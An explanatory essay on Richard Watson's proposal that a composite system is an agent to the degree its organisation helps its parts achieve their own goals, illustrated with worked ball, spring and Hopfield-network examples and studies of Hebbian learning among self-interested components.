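# When a Whole Is an Agent: Defining Agency Relative to a System's Parts Without Assuming Survival or Reproduction

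## The question and the ideas it needs

In biology and philosophy, an agent is a system that acts towards goals. People ascribe goals to bacteria, to the cells of a body, to the body itself and to ant colonies, so one supposed agent is often part of another. If an animal's cells have goals, the animal may have a further goal that its cells lack, or "the animal's goal" may only be shorthand for what the cells are doing. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), Richard Watson of the University of Southampton proposes that a whole is an agent to the degree that its organisation lets its parts achieve their own goals better than they otherwise would.

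A composite system, or whole, is any system one can describe as a set of interacting parts. Its organisation is the pattern of relations among those parts. Scattering a sponge's cells in a dish changes their organisation but leaves the parts the same.

In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a human white blood cell chasing a bacterium among red blood cells and engulfing it. Ball (2023) remarks in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that it is nearly impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey, although the cell is presumably just following a chemical trail. The chase is also part of the body's defence against infection, and it is much less clear whose goal that defence is.

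Watson grants, for the sake of argument, that a body does nothing except what its cells do in interaction, but resists the conclusion that only cells can have goals. The premise explains how a body works once its cells are organised, but not why they are organised that way rather than another. Ball adds that atoms have no emotions, and nobody concludes that emotions are unreal. Explaining the parts by a goal of the whole raises another problem, because the goal then seems to come from nowhere. Watson borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "skyhook" for an explanation that hangs from nothing.

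### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether a colony or a body is really an agent tend to mix three questions: whether it is an agent at all, whether it is more of an agent than its parts, and whether calling it an agent is useful.

Deciding whether something is an agent at all requires a threshold. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) set a deliberately low one. A system is a candidate for having goals if it can keep itself in existence and reproduce without having to occupy a particular place in a larger machine. Most organisms and many insect colonies meet this threshold, while genes and organs generally do not.

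Describing something in terms of a purpose can be useful even if it has no goals. The heart fails Bourrat and Barron's test for having goals, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often explanation enough. They reckon that a full mechanical account would fill a book, with sections on the flow of fluids through elastic vessels and on the chemistry of muscle and nerve. Dennett's "intentional stance" allows us to treat anything as a rational agent whenever doing so helps us predict it. Ball gives the example of a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path, but the best way to predict anything about the pigeon is to assume that it has the goal of not hitting the ground. Such descriptions can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees were there to serve the queen, and Bourrat and Barron point out that this belief hid a more complicated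 relation, in which the workers collectively control her.

One can compare a whole with its parts without setting a threshold for agency or judging usefulness, just as one can say which of two people is taller without deciding who counts as tall. A whole could be more of an agent than its parts and still fall below any reasonable threshold. Watson asks whether a multicellular organism is more of an agent than its cells, regardless of whether cells count as agents. Watson accepts that the answer may change if one divides the organism into organs instead. Bourrat and Barron cross candidacy with usefulness in a two-by-two table, which leaves no place for this comparison, so they and Watson may disagree less than they appear to.

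### Why a definition of agency needs a norm

A stone that rolls into a valley and a bird that flies back to its nest both change position. But calling the nest the bird's goal implies that the bird succeeds if it arrives and fails if it gets lost. Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach a certain outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles. A norm is the standard by which one outcome counts as better for a system than another.

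Philosophers usually list the norm among several ingredients of agency. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* gives a typical list: an agent has a clear inside and outside, is the source of its own activity, and acts according to its own norms or goals. Some of these ingredients are easier to define exactly than others. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) mathematically defines entities, actions and perceptions in small model universes that run on fixed laws, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. This was a choice of scope and does not prove that goals cannot be defined. Still, one can describe everything that happens in such a universe, including which part acted on which, without saying whether anything went well.

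Hypothetical cases can only partly show whether a system has its own goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which deals with when several individuals form a single agent, ties goal-directedness to what a system would have done in different circumstances. If someone moves a bird's nest and the bird flies to the new site, that is evidence that the bird was trying to reach the nest. But the same test would identify a guided missile's target as its goal, and that goal seems to belong to the people who built the missile. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes a system whose own organisation generates its norms from one whose apparent goal an observer or designer has assigned.

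Biologists usually take the norm from survival and reproduction, so what is good for an organism is what raises its fitness, meaning its expected success at both. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats the philosopher Samir Okasha's example that one can think of a cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive across the generations, and of its spines as a strategy against the animals that would eat it. The default deserves its popularity because it applies to a cactus and a cheetah alike and settles which of an organism's many apparent goals to count. One can say equally well that the cheetah aims to catch prey and that it aims to leave offspring. Bourrat and Barron observe that these goals belong to different timescales and choose to consider only survival and reproduction.

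### Where survival and reproduction give no answer

Some composite systems have no lineage. A hurricane leaves no offspring, and neither, in any ordinary sense, does an ecosystem. Asking whether such systems are agents requires a norm that does not include reproduction. Watson notes that authors often keep survival and drop reproduction, which makes persistence the goal. But a cyclone also maintains an ordered form for a while by dissipating energy, and Ball does not think this gives it goals. Watson considers tying agency to survival and reproduction understandable in biology but unnecessarily limiting.

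Organisms are a harder case, because they have not always been units that reproduce. The cells of an animal descend from cells that lived alone. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) states that all individuals consist of parts that used to be individuals. Biologists call the change an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which entities that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Under the default, only the cells have goals before the transition, and the whole has one afterwards because it then has a fitness. During the transition, the organisation that will make the group a reproducing unit is taking shape. Helping the group to reproduce as a unit cannot explain why that organisation first appeared, because the group did not yet reproduce that way.

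In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) make this point from within evolutionary theory. Evolution by natural selection needs discrete individuals that reproduce and pass on their traits. Selection among groups presupposes these properties, so it cannot explain how groups first came to have them. In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) also find it difficult to describe such transitions to individuality without circularity.

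Bourrat and colleagues offer a solution they call ecological scaffolding, in which the environment at first provides the group structure that the group later maintains itself. Suppose that cells live on separate patches and occasionally disperse to new ones. The cells on each patch then form a discrete group, with something like parent and offspring groups, before they have evolved any adaptation to group life. The cells may later evolve such an adaptation, such as a matrix that holds them together without the patches.

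So the gap does not refute the default, because its defender can reply that the group had no goal until it became a unit of selection, and that ecology explains how it became one. But this reply implies that, while the whole is still forming, no arrangement of the cells counts as better for the whole than any other, only as better for the cells. The cells' interests may differ from those of the resulting whole. In a project description, the John Templeton Foundation characterises the change as one from components that serve their own survival and reproduction to components that serve those of the organism, even where the two conflict.

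### Balls on slopes

Watson builds up to the comparison of whole and parts from a ball rolling downhill under gravity, which nobody would call an agent. The configuration of a system is the state of all its parts at one moment, which for a single ball is just its position. The ball stops where the ground rises in every direction. This position is a local optimum, a configuration that no single small change improves, even if there is lower ground beyond the next ridge. The ball will end in the same hollow from many starting points, but it cannot go around an obstacle, so its behaviour is not goal-directed.

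The ball gets stuck because its movements in different directions depend on one another. If the north-south and east-west slopes were simple and independent, the ball could descend along each until it reached the lowest point. On real hills, a step that takes it down in one direction may take it up by more in the other. This kind of dependence is a constraint. Evolutionary biologists use the same picture upside down, with a population that climbs towards a peak of fitness and may stop on a lower peak.

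With several balls instead of one, each on its own simple slope, all of them reach the bottom if nothing connects them. If they constrain one another, some may reach the bottom only if others do not. Parts are frustrated when the constraints between them prevent all their goals from being met at once. The energy of a configuration is a single number that measures the total frustration in it, so lower energy is better for the parts taken together.

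Three balls are enough to show this with numbers. Each of the balls A, B and C can sit either on a ledge at height 1 or at the bottom, at height 0. The energy is the total height plus two possible penalties. A stiff spring joins A and B, and adds 2 when their heights differ. A and C share a hollow at the bottom that is too narrow for both, so having both at the bottom also adds 2.

| Position of A, B, C | Total height | Spring | Squeeze | Energy |
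|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up, down | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| up, down, down | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| down, down, down | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| down, down, up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No configuration has an energy of zero, so some frustration is unavoidable. Suppose the system starts with A and B on their ledges and C at the bottom, at an energy of 2. Moving A alone would raise the energy to 5, and moving either B or C alone would raise it to 3, so the system is at a local optimum. Yet it could reach an energy of 1 by first lowering B, temporarily raising the energy to 3, then lowering A, and then raising C. Accepting a worse state for a time to reach a better one is delayed gratification, which balls that respond only to the slope beneath them will not show.

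The final configuration is better in total but worse for C, which began at the bottom and ends on its ledge. Total energy does not distinguish a case where every ball gains from one where two balls gain and a third loses. Using it as the measure also assumes that balls ought to be low. Watson himself suggests that perhaps balls are supposed to get stuck, since that is what they do. We can call one configuration better than another only if we first grant the parts their goals.

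### Five positions

On Watson's view, part-relative agency, a whole is an agent to the degree that its organisation lets its parts meet their own goals better. A second view derives a system's goals from the effects for which natural selection favoured its traits. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) accordingly rejects the claim that organisms have an agency that mechanism and adaptation cannot explain. A third view grounds goals in self-maintenance, a system's activity in keeping up the conditions of its own existence. Those who infer goals from observed behaviour look for a system that returns to its course after disturbances. They can accept the claim in *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) that such a system is guided by a field outside it, meaning a physical structure spread out in space. The last view requires unanimous gain, so that every member of a composite,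 and not only their total, does at least as well as on its own. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* takes a similar position in biology, where a physiological contribution to the whole is not enough for individuality without a suitable link in fitness.

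## Judging the whole by how well its parts do

Watson starts with an observer who sees a ball roll up a slope. A ball that responds only to gravity and the ground beneath it always rolls downhill, so something else must be affecting this one. It may simply be momentum, since a ball that has just come down a long hill will roll some way up the next one. An observer who records the ball's velocity as well as its position can predict its whole path, including the uphill stretches.

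Watson divides a system's variables into external ones, which the observer records, and internal ones, which the observer does not. The ball's position, the slope and gravity are external, and the ball's momentum is internal. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024), which Watson co-wrote, makes a similar division for systems with many parts. The external variables are the states of the parts, which change quickly, and the internal variables are the interactions between the parts, which change slowly.

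Given this division, saying that a system acts of its own accord means only that its external circumstances alone do not explain what it does. The division also makes agency depend on the observer, because someone who recorded different variables would place the division elsewhere. Watson accepts that agency depends on which variables one observes, which is a narrower claim than saying that it is in the eye of the beholder.

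### Different is not yet better

An internal state could in principle make a ball do anything, such as circle a hill for ever. Watson therefore requires an agent's behaviour to be not only unexplained by the external variables but also better. He defines "better" using two functions over the same set of configurations.

The objective function measures how well each configuration satisfies the original constraints, with lower values being better. The system moves to lower values of its energy function until no small step takes it any lower. In a system without any relevant internal state, the two functions are the same, and the system stops at the first local optimum it reaches. To reach a better configuration, it must follow an energy function that differs from the objective function. An organised system therefore still minimises its energy function, but Watson judges it by how low a value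 of the objective function it reaches.

A simulation by Buckley and colleagues shows how far behaviour can change without improving. They connected 15 masses with springs that slowly give way under strain, as real springs do. At first the system came to rest in many configurations, depending on where it started. The researchers picked one of these arbitrarily and left the system there while the springs gave way. Afterwards more than 98% of random starting points led back to that configuration. The springs were also less strained there than before, because their lengths had adjusted to it. But nothing in the procedure made that configuration a good solution to the original constraints.

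Watson himself raises a harder objection by asking why low points on the objective function should count as good. That function is just the energy function of another system, the one without the internal state. The organised system reaches lower points on it than the other system does, but this difference between the two systems doesn't make lower points better.

### Good for the parts

Biologists would normally answer this objection by appealing to the fitness of the whole. Watson instead asks whether the whole's behaviour is good for its parts. He replaces the single ball on a many-dimensional landscape with many balls, each on its own slope. The mathematics hardly changes, because it takes ten numbers to describe either one ball's position in ten dimensions or the positions of ten balls on ten slopes. But each dimension now belongs to a part, and each part has a default behaviour, which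 is to roll downhill when nothing interferes.

Given that goal, one configuration is better than another if it lets the balls get lower. The objective function now describes the goals of the parts and the constraints between them, while the energy function describes the behaviour of the organised whole. Watson measures quality either by how many constraints a configuration resolves or by the total energy. These measures can rank configurations differently, for instance when one ball drops a long way and two others rise a little, so anyone who applies the definition has to choose between them.

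Watson admits that this seems only to move the problem, because the parts now need a norm instead of the whole. He replies that the comparison is objective once the parts' goals are given, even if someone chose those goals arbitrarily, just as there is a fact about who won a chess game even though the rules are arbitrary. His approach doesn't explain how agency first arises from inanimate matter, but it lets him ask how agency changes from one level of organisation to the next. A whole is more of an agent than its parts if it makes them do what they normally do to a greater degree, as if the constraints between them had eased.

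*Mind Everywhere*, which defends talk of goals for groups of cells, counts a collection of components as an agent to the extent that they work together well enough to achieve the agent's goals, which differ in scale or kind from their own. This definition and Watson's both come in degrees, but they can disagree about a case. Watson mentions tubules in the body that keep their diameter despite massive changes in the size of their cells. If keeping that diameter is a goal of the tubule, it succeeds by the *Mind Everywhere* definition however the cells fare. By Watson's definition, keeping the diameter counts as a success only if the cells do better as a result, which requires separate evidence.

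Watson also distinguishes his proposal from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on free energy. Both involve information about the environment. In Friston's theory this information reduces the system's surprise at its environment, whereas in Watson's it reduces frustration among the system's parts.

### The comparison as a formula

Watson describes the comparison in words: take the total frustration of the system at rest under the original organisation of its parts, and compare it with the total frustration at rest under the new organisation. With *E* for the objective function, one can write the gain *G* as

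*G* = average *E* at rest under the baseline − average *E* at rest under the new organisation

Both averages run over the same starting points and use the original constraints. *G* is positive when the new organisation serves the parts better and negative when it serves them worse. *G* has the same units as the energy, so comparing systems with different constraints requires putting their scores on a common scale.

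We can work this out by hand for the three balls A, B and C from the earlier example. The energy is again the number of balls on their ledges, plus 2 for the spring if A and B are at different heights, plus 2 for the squeeze if A and C are both at the bottom. Suppose the system starts equally often in each of its eight configurations. At each step, we pick a ball at random from those whose move would lower the energy and move it, stopping when no such move is left.

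In half of all cases, the balls then come to rest with A and B on their ledges and C at the bottom, at an energy of 2. In the other half, A and B are at the bottom and C is on its ledge, at an energy of 1. The baseline average is therefore 1.5.

We can compare two changes to the connections. In one, the spring between A and B becomes softer, so it adds only 0.5 when their heights differ. In the other, the original spring stays and a second link adds 2 whenever both are on their ledges.

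| Organisation | Resting configurations (A, B, C) | Average by its own energy function | Average by the original constraints | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | up, up, down (half); down, down, up (half) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Softer spring | up, down, down (half); down, down, up (half) | 1.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Second link | down, down, up (always) | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

The softer spring shows why both averages must use the original constraints. By those constraints, the softened system does worse than the baseline, because half the time it stops with A up and B down, which the original spring strongly resists. By its own energy function, it would appear to do better, with an average energy of 1.25 against 1.5. The second link removes the resting place at energy 2, so the balls always reach the best configuration. Ball C still ends on its ledge, and *G* is positive only because the total improves.

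Buckley and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 300 masses on a plane and springs between about half of the pairs. The energy of a spring is ½*k*(*r* − *l*)², where *k* is its stiffness, *r* the distance between the two masses and *l* the spring's natural length. The objective function is the sum of these energies over all the original springs. As before, the springs slowly yielded, but this time they repeatedly disturbed the masses, so the system came to rest in many configurations while its springs were changing.

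To score a configuration that the changed system reached, they transferred it to a copy of the original springs, let it settle and recorded the energy. They compared this with the energy that the original system reached after an identical disturbance. The changed system ended up at lower energies than any that the original system had found. In eight of ten runs, the lowest energy that it finally reached was more than three standard deviations from the original system's average, and the median distance was 3.4. (They used the logarithm of the energy for this calculation.)

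Their statistic differs slightly from *G* because it uses the lowest final energy instead of the average. This probably makes little difference, since the changed system had by then converged on a few configurations of very low energy. The changed system also benefits from a final drop in energy when each configuration settles on the original springs.

Another difficulty with scoring by a copy is that once the real springs have changed, the original constraints exist only in the researchers' records. A second experiment avoids this by using two sets of springs. Rigidly elastic springs represent the problem and never change, while weaker ones give way and finally exert no force, so only the problem springs act on the system when it comes to rest. Again, 80% of runs ended more than three standard deviations from the original average.

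In the three-ball example, the second link came from outside. Watson asks whether a system organised by a designer should count as an agent, and considers reserving the term for systems whose parts can acquire the organisation themselves. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) reviews the separate question of how parts might do so in neural networks, and *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) addresses it for evolution.

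### Delayed gratification as the sign of agency

A system that moves in small steps can leave a local optimum only through delayed gratification. Watson takes the term from psychology, where the standard test is a choice between one marshmallow now and two later.

The second link makes the three balls behave in this way. If they start in the resting place at energy 2, where the baseline system would stay, they now take the detour from the earlier example, in which B drops, then A drops, and then C rises. The energy under the original constraints rises to 3 before it falls to 1, but the system's own energy function, which includes the new link, falls from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1. An observer who knows only the original constraints sees the balls accept a setback to reach a better state, while one who also knows about the link sees them move to lower energy at every step. Both descriptions are correct,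 so Watson can speak of goals without denying that the system has a complete mechanical explanation.

A temporary setback is not enough for agency, however. If someone shakes the whole apparatus at random, the balls will sometimes jump out of a poor resting place and land in a better one. Something similar happens in a cooling metal, which Buckley and colleagues cite as a physical system that can find better arrangements than the nearest local optimum. A cooling metal could therefore have a positive *G*, since *G* measures only how much the parts gain. Watson excludes such cases by also requiring that the detours suit the particular landscape and not come from random disturbance. When they do suit it, he describes the internal state as information about the world.

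Watson also slightly overstates his case by writing as if a gain always required delayed gratification. Suppose that the three balls start with A and C on their ledges and B at the bottom. In the baseline system, some of the downhill routes from there end in the poorer resting place. The second link blocks those routes, so the average outcome improves even though the energy never rises on the way. Watson describes another exception, drawing on *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, a study of how active parts come to form a larger agent. If the relations between parts affect the timing of their actions, groups of parts can move together, and the system can jump to a better configuration without passing through the poor ones in between. Delayed gratification is therefore good evidence that a whole is organised in the relevant way, but a whole that doesn't show it may still be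 organised that way.

### How little is enough

How far a system can delay gratification depends on how much information it has. At one extreme, Watson imagines a system that knows its landscape in detail and can pass through a long series of configurations that look terrible to reach a better one.

The ball with momentum is near the other extreme. The longer it has rolled in one direction, the more momentum it has, so its speed is a crude record of the ground it has covered. If the ground ahead resembles the ground behind, the momentum may carry it over a small ridge into a lower hollow. Watson concedes that such a ball can do better than one without momentum, and so scores slightly above zero. But momentum is a single quantity with a direction, so it records very little, and the ball retains nothing of its earlier path once it turns round.

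The concession depends on the landscape. If the next hollow is usually higher than the last, momentum will tend to carry the ball past the better resting place, and its score will be negative. The example also fits the final definition less well than it fits the earlier stages, because momentum is an internal state of one ball. To treat momentum as the organisation of a composite system, one has to regard the ball's movements in different directions as the parts.

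Watson offers a scale of agency rather than a threshold, so the fact that a rolling ball gets a score does not refute the definition. Buckley and colleagues do set a threshold, but for adaptation rather than agency. They classify a ball that rolls to the nearest low point as trivial, since otherwise almost any physical system would qualify. To count as adaptive, a system must get better at finding good solutions as it gains experience. A ball with momentum also fails this test, because releasing it from the same spot gives the same result every time.

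### Organs in a body and cells in a colony

Watson applies the definition to two biological cases. In one, the whole is an organism and the parts are its organs. We first have to specify what each organ ought to do, for example that a heart ought to maintain a certain blood flow and a kidney ought to filter at a certain rate. We can then ask whether the organism's organisation lets its organs meet these norms better than some other arrangement would.

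The difficulty is that we normally learn what a heart ought to do from its role in the body. If the norm for each organ already describes what the body needs from it, it is no surprise that organs do best in a body. Watson thinks the approach may be more natural for cells, because they have an evolutionary history as individuals. Unlike hearts, an animal's cells descend from ancestors that lived alone.

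In the other case, the parts are cells, and Watson assumes that each has the goal of surviving and reproducing. The cells cannot all do this well at once, because resources are limited and their interests conflict. Watson compares an organised body with a disorganised colony of cells, rather than with a single cell living alone. The colony settles into a local optimum, in which each cell does as well as it can given what its neighbours are doing. He argues that the body does better, because colonies of single-celled organisms do not normally reach tens of trillions of cells or last for decades on land.

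The body achieves this partly by restraining its cells. Development controls which somatic cells (those that do not produce eggs or sperm) divide and how much. Unrestrained division would benefit a cell's line for a while. In Watson's terms, the organisation lets cells forgo such short-term gains for larger ones later, which is another case of delayed gratification.

This comparison is much looser than the one with springs. Watson gives no energy function for cells and computes no average. His evidence is the number of cells in a body and how long the body lasts. These facts describe the cells as a population and do not show that each cell, or even most cells, leaves more descendants than it would have in the colony. The example makes it plausible that *G* is positive for a body if success is measured by the number of living cells, but a different measure of a cell's success might give a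 different answer. Watson accepts that the organism's agency may be different or absent if the agency of its parts is defined differently, and critics dispute whether anyone can choose the parts, goals and baseline without deciding the result in advance.

### Where fitness drops out and where it may remain

Watson does not assume that the whole has the goals of surviving and reproducing, so one can assess its agency even if it has no fitness and cannot reproduce. His definition requires only that the parts have some goals. When he compares the body and the colony, he assumes that the parts aim to survive and reproduce, and he recommends this assumption to anyone who thinks that biological agency makes sense only in connection with natural selection.

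This lets the definition apply to groups of cells that do not yet reproduce as a unit. Each cell already has its own fitness, so one arrangement can be better than another for the cells before the group has any fitness. The same is true of an ecosystem, which has no offspring although its members do. The hurricane is harder to score because nothing in it reproduces, so one would first have to say what a parcel of air is supposed to achieve.

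Even when the parts' goals are fitness goals, Watson's account gives a different result from a test that requires the members' fitness to be linked. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* discusses microbes that contribute to their host's physiology but often gain no fitness from the association. On that paper's account, such a microbe and its host do not form an individual of any kind. On Watson's account, if fitness is the only goal, the microbe adds nothing to the total, but the host's cells may still gain from its presence, in which case the whole composed of host and microbe has a positive score.

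In the cell colony, Watson has only moved fitness down a level, as someone who grounds all goals in natural selection could object. The objection doesn't apply to the springs, because the simulation gives a score even though neither the masses nor the system reproduces. But the springs also need a goal, and Watson gives them one by treating lower energy as better. One could apply the definition to the cells too and derive their agency from the goals of their molecules, but then the molecules would need goals.

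## How self-interested parts can form such a whole

The extra link that helped the three balls came from outside the system, but nobody installs the links between a body's cells. Watson therefore has to explain how parts can become helpfully organised when each responds only to its own situation. He uses the Hopfield network, a simple model of connected nerve cells that John Hopfield introduced in 1982.

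Each part of a Hopfield network is in one of two states, +1 or −1. Two parts satisfy a positive link by being in the same state, and a negative link by being in opposite states. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between parts *i* and *j*, and *s*ᵢ is the state of part *i*, the energy is

*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all links. Parts change state one at a time, and only if the change lowers the energy, so the network eventually comes to rest at a local optimum. If the links represent the constraints of some problem, the resting configuration is a solution to it, though usually not the best one.

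A Hopfield network can also serve as a memory. Hebbian learning strengthens the link between two parts when they are in the same state and weakens it when they are in opposite states. If the links change this way while the network rests in some configuration, the network will later return to that configuration from similar starting points.

*Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2011) combines the two uses. The links initially represent a problem. The network settles, a disturbance scrambles its states, and it settles again, perhaps in a different configuration. As this cycle repeats, Hebbian learning slowly changes the links. Since the network spends most of its time at rest, the links come to record which states occur together in its resting configurations. The network thus acquires a model of its own behaviour, hence the term “self-modelling”.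 The procedure does not reward the network as a whole for reaching a low energy.

Changes in the links matter, not just changes in the parts, because links record how parts relate to one another. This lets a network store several patterns and also produce new ones that resemble them. Buckley and colleagues give the contrasting example of a bed of clay, which loses the imprint of one object when another is pressed in, because each point of the surface yields on its own.

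### A network of four parts

An invented example with four parts shows the steps. Parts 1 and 2 have a link of strength 2, and so do parts 3 and 4. Links of strength 0.5 connect part 1 to part 3 and part 2 to part 4. All the links are positive, so the best configuration has all four parts in the same state, with an energy of −(2 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = −5.

When parts 1 and 2 are at +1 and parts 3 and 4 are at −1, the two opposed pairs satisfy the strong links but not the weak ones. The energy is then −(2 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5) = −3. The opposed pairs are stuck because flipping any one part would break a strong link to satisfy a weak one, which would raise the energy to 0.

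Four parts have 16 possible configurations. Suppose the network starts once in each, and the most favourable flip always happens first. Fourteen starts end with all parts alike, and the other two, which begin as opposed pairs, stay that way. The average energy at rest is −4.75. Parts within a pair always match at rest, so their correlation is 1. Parts from different pairs match in 14 cases and differ in two, so their correlation is (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75.

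Over many disturbances, Hebbian learning strengthens each of the six possible links in proportion to these correlations. If it adds four times the correlation, the strong links grow from 2 to 6 and the weak ones from 0.5 to 3.5. Parts 1 and 4, which had no link, now have one of strength 3, and so do parts 2 and 3.

| Configuration | Energy by the original links | Energy by the links after learning |
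|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs | −3 | 1 |
| One part flipped | 0 | 0 |
| All parts alike | −5 | −25 |

With the new links, the opposed pairs are no longer stuck, because each step from there to the best configuration lowers the energy. Measured with the original links, the energy on this route rises from −3 to 0 before falling to −5, which is delayed gratification. All 16 starts now end at −5, so the gain *G* is −4.75 − (−5) = 0.25. If learning had added three times the correlations or less, the opposed pairs would have stayed stuck.

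### When learning does not help

Whether learning helps can depend on the order in which the parts move. Suppose that parts are picked at random and each flips if that lowers the energy, instead of the most favourable flip going first. If part 1 is at −1 and the others are at +1, flipping part 1 makes all four alike, while flipping part 2 produces opposed pairs. Both flips lower the energy, and each is equally likely to come first.

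As a result, half of all starts now get stuck as opposed pairs, and the average energy at rest is −4. Parts from different pairs match as often as they differ, so their correlation is 0, and learning strengthens only the links within each pair. With the new links, the opposed pairs have an energy of −11, and flipping one part would still raise it to 0, so they are stuck more firmly than before. The average energy at rest, calculated with the original links, is still −4, and *G* is zero.

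Both versions of the example have the same links and energies, but their resting configurations have different basins of attraction. A configuration's basin is the set of starting points from which the network settles into it. Hebbian learning depends on how often a configuration occurs, not on how good it is, so it helps only if better configurations have larger basins and the network therefore visits them more often.

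Learning can also do harm if it is too fast. Suppose the most favourable flip again goes first, but the network happens to begin as opposed pairs, and this one visit changes every link by 3, strengthening links between matching parts and weakening all others. Under the new links, the configuration with all parts alike has an energy of 1, so the network no longer rests there, and every start leads to opposed pairs. The average energy under the original links is now −3, and *G* is −1.75.

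Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, observed the same kind of failure in a ring of 100 parts, where neighbours had the strongest links. At a learning rate of 0.00003, stretches of agreeing parts grew over the course of 5,000 disturbances until the whole ring agreed, which was the best configuration. At twice that rate, the ring settled permanently into two opposed stretches.

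### Why self-interested parts follow Hebb's rule

A brain may learn by Hebb's rule because natural selection favoured brains that did. The members of a society or the species in an ecosystem have no such reason to follow the rule, but Watson, Mills and Buckley's *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* shows that they will if each changes its links to its own immediate advantage.

In their model, the utility of agent *i* is

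*u*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents *j*. The agent chooses whichever state gives it the higher utility. If it can also change the strength of one link by a small amount Δ*w*, its utility changes by Δ*w* × *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ. It therefore gains by strengthening the link if the two agents are in the same state, and by weakening it if they are in opposite states. This is true even if the link was negative to begin with, and it is exactly Hebb's rule. For instance, people who want to agree with their friends can change their own opinions, but they can also see more of the friends who already agree with them.

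Natural selection can have the same effect without anyone making a choice. Suppose random mutations change the links, and a beneficial mutation spreads with probability proportional to its benefit. The expected change in a link is then again proportional to *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ.

Watson and colleagues divide each link into an original part, which the agents cannot change, and a part they can change. As in the spring experiments, they measure total utility using only the original part of each link. Total utility counts each link twice, once for each agent it connects, so measured this way it is −2 times the energy. This measure raises the question of whose interests the agents are serving.

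In the four-part example, suppose the pairs are opposed after learning. If part 1 flips, its utility rises from −0.5 to 0.5 when measured by the current links, but falls from 1.5 to −1.5 when measured by the original links. Once part 2 also flips, part 1's utility by the original links rises to 2.5.

If the learned links bring real benefits, part 1 never acts against its interests, but the score leaves out some of what it gains. The score is complete if the links are only habits or expectations, but then part 1 is temporarily acting against its true interests. A related model by Adam Davies and others distinguishes the game that agents perceive from the game they are really playing. Watson and colleagues describe these agents as creatures of habit with a growing preference for the status quo. This preference sometimes leads them to choose options that lower their true utility, but the resting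 configurations they reach have a higher total utility. The parts in these models are self-interested only in the sense that they follow their immediate incentives, which earlier learning may have distorted.

### A hundred agents in twenty groups

Watson and colleagues tested the idea on a network of 100 agents in 20 groups of five. Links had a strength of 1 within groups and 0.01 between them. The network is stable whenever the agents within each group are all in the same state, so it has 2²⁰ stable configurations, slightly over a million. Only two of these are optimal, the ones in which all 100 agents are in the same state.

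The researchers repeatedly put every agent into a random state, let the network settle and then changed each link by 0.002 in the direction that benefited the agents. Across 100 independent runs, the network first reached one of the two best configurations after an average of 76 resets, compared with 1,010 when the links kept their original values.

After 150 disturbances with learning, the network reached a best configuration in 95.8% of trials, compared with 0.08% before learning. The 0.08% represents only two successes in 2,500 trials, so the time to the first success is stronger evidence of how rare success originally was. Over those 150 disturbances, learning could have changed a link's strength by at most 0.3, which is much less than the original strength of links within groups but 30 times that of links between groups.

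This network meets the condition about basins. If all the resting configurations had equally large basins, the network would settle into one of the two best about once in 524,000 trials. Even without learning, it did so about once in 1,000 trials, so their basins must have been roughly 500 times as large as an equal share.

This is probably because groups of five can be almost evenly split. If three members are in one state and two in the other, each of the three has two partners in the same state and two in the other. The weak links to other groups then determine whether it flips, which tends to bring its group into line with the majority elsewhere. In the four-part example with random moves, the strong link always outweighs the weak one, so the weak links have no such influence.

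Buckley and colleagues give a more general reason why low-energy configurations tend to have large basins. If an energy function is the sum of many pairwise interactions, its steepness is limited, so a deep hollow also has to be wide. Watson, Mills and Buckley conjecture that better resting configurations have larger basins on average even when the links are not symmetric, but they accept that this will not always be true.

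### Finding configurations the network has never visited

The links must have made the best configurations easier to reach before the network had ever been in them, because a memory of past configurations would not explain why the first success came so much sooner. Watson distinguishes conservative organisation, which only preserves good configurations already found, from innovative organisation, which also promotes new ones. He considers the innovative kind necessary for genuine problem-solving.

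A second invented example shows how learning can promote a configuration that has never occurred. Suppose a network of five parts visits five resting configurations. In each one, four parts match and one differs, and it is a different part each time. Any two parts then match in three of the five configurations and differ in two, so Hebbian learning slightly strengthens every link. The configuration that best fits these learned links alone is the one with all five parts alike, although the network has never been in it.

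Something similar happens with whole groups. One resting configuration may have some groups in the right state and another may have the rest, so together they contain all the pieces of the best configuration. New combinations of such pieces are usually a nuisance in a network used as a memory, because it recalls something it never stored. But *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* recounts that researchers saw value in them as early as the 1990s. One found that a network exposed to enough patterns can capture their underlying statistical structure, and others compared the combinations to the way a brain forms concepts.

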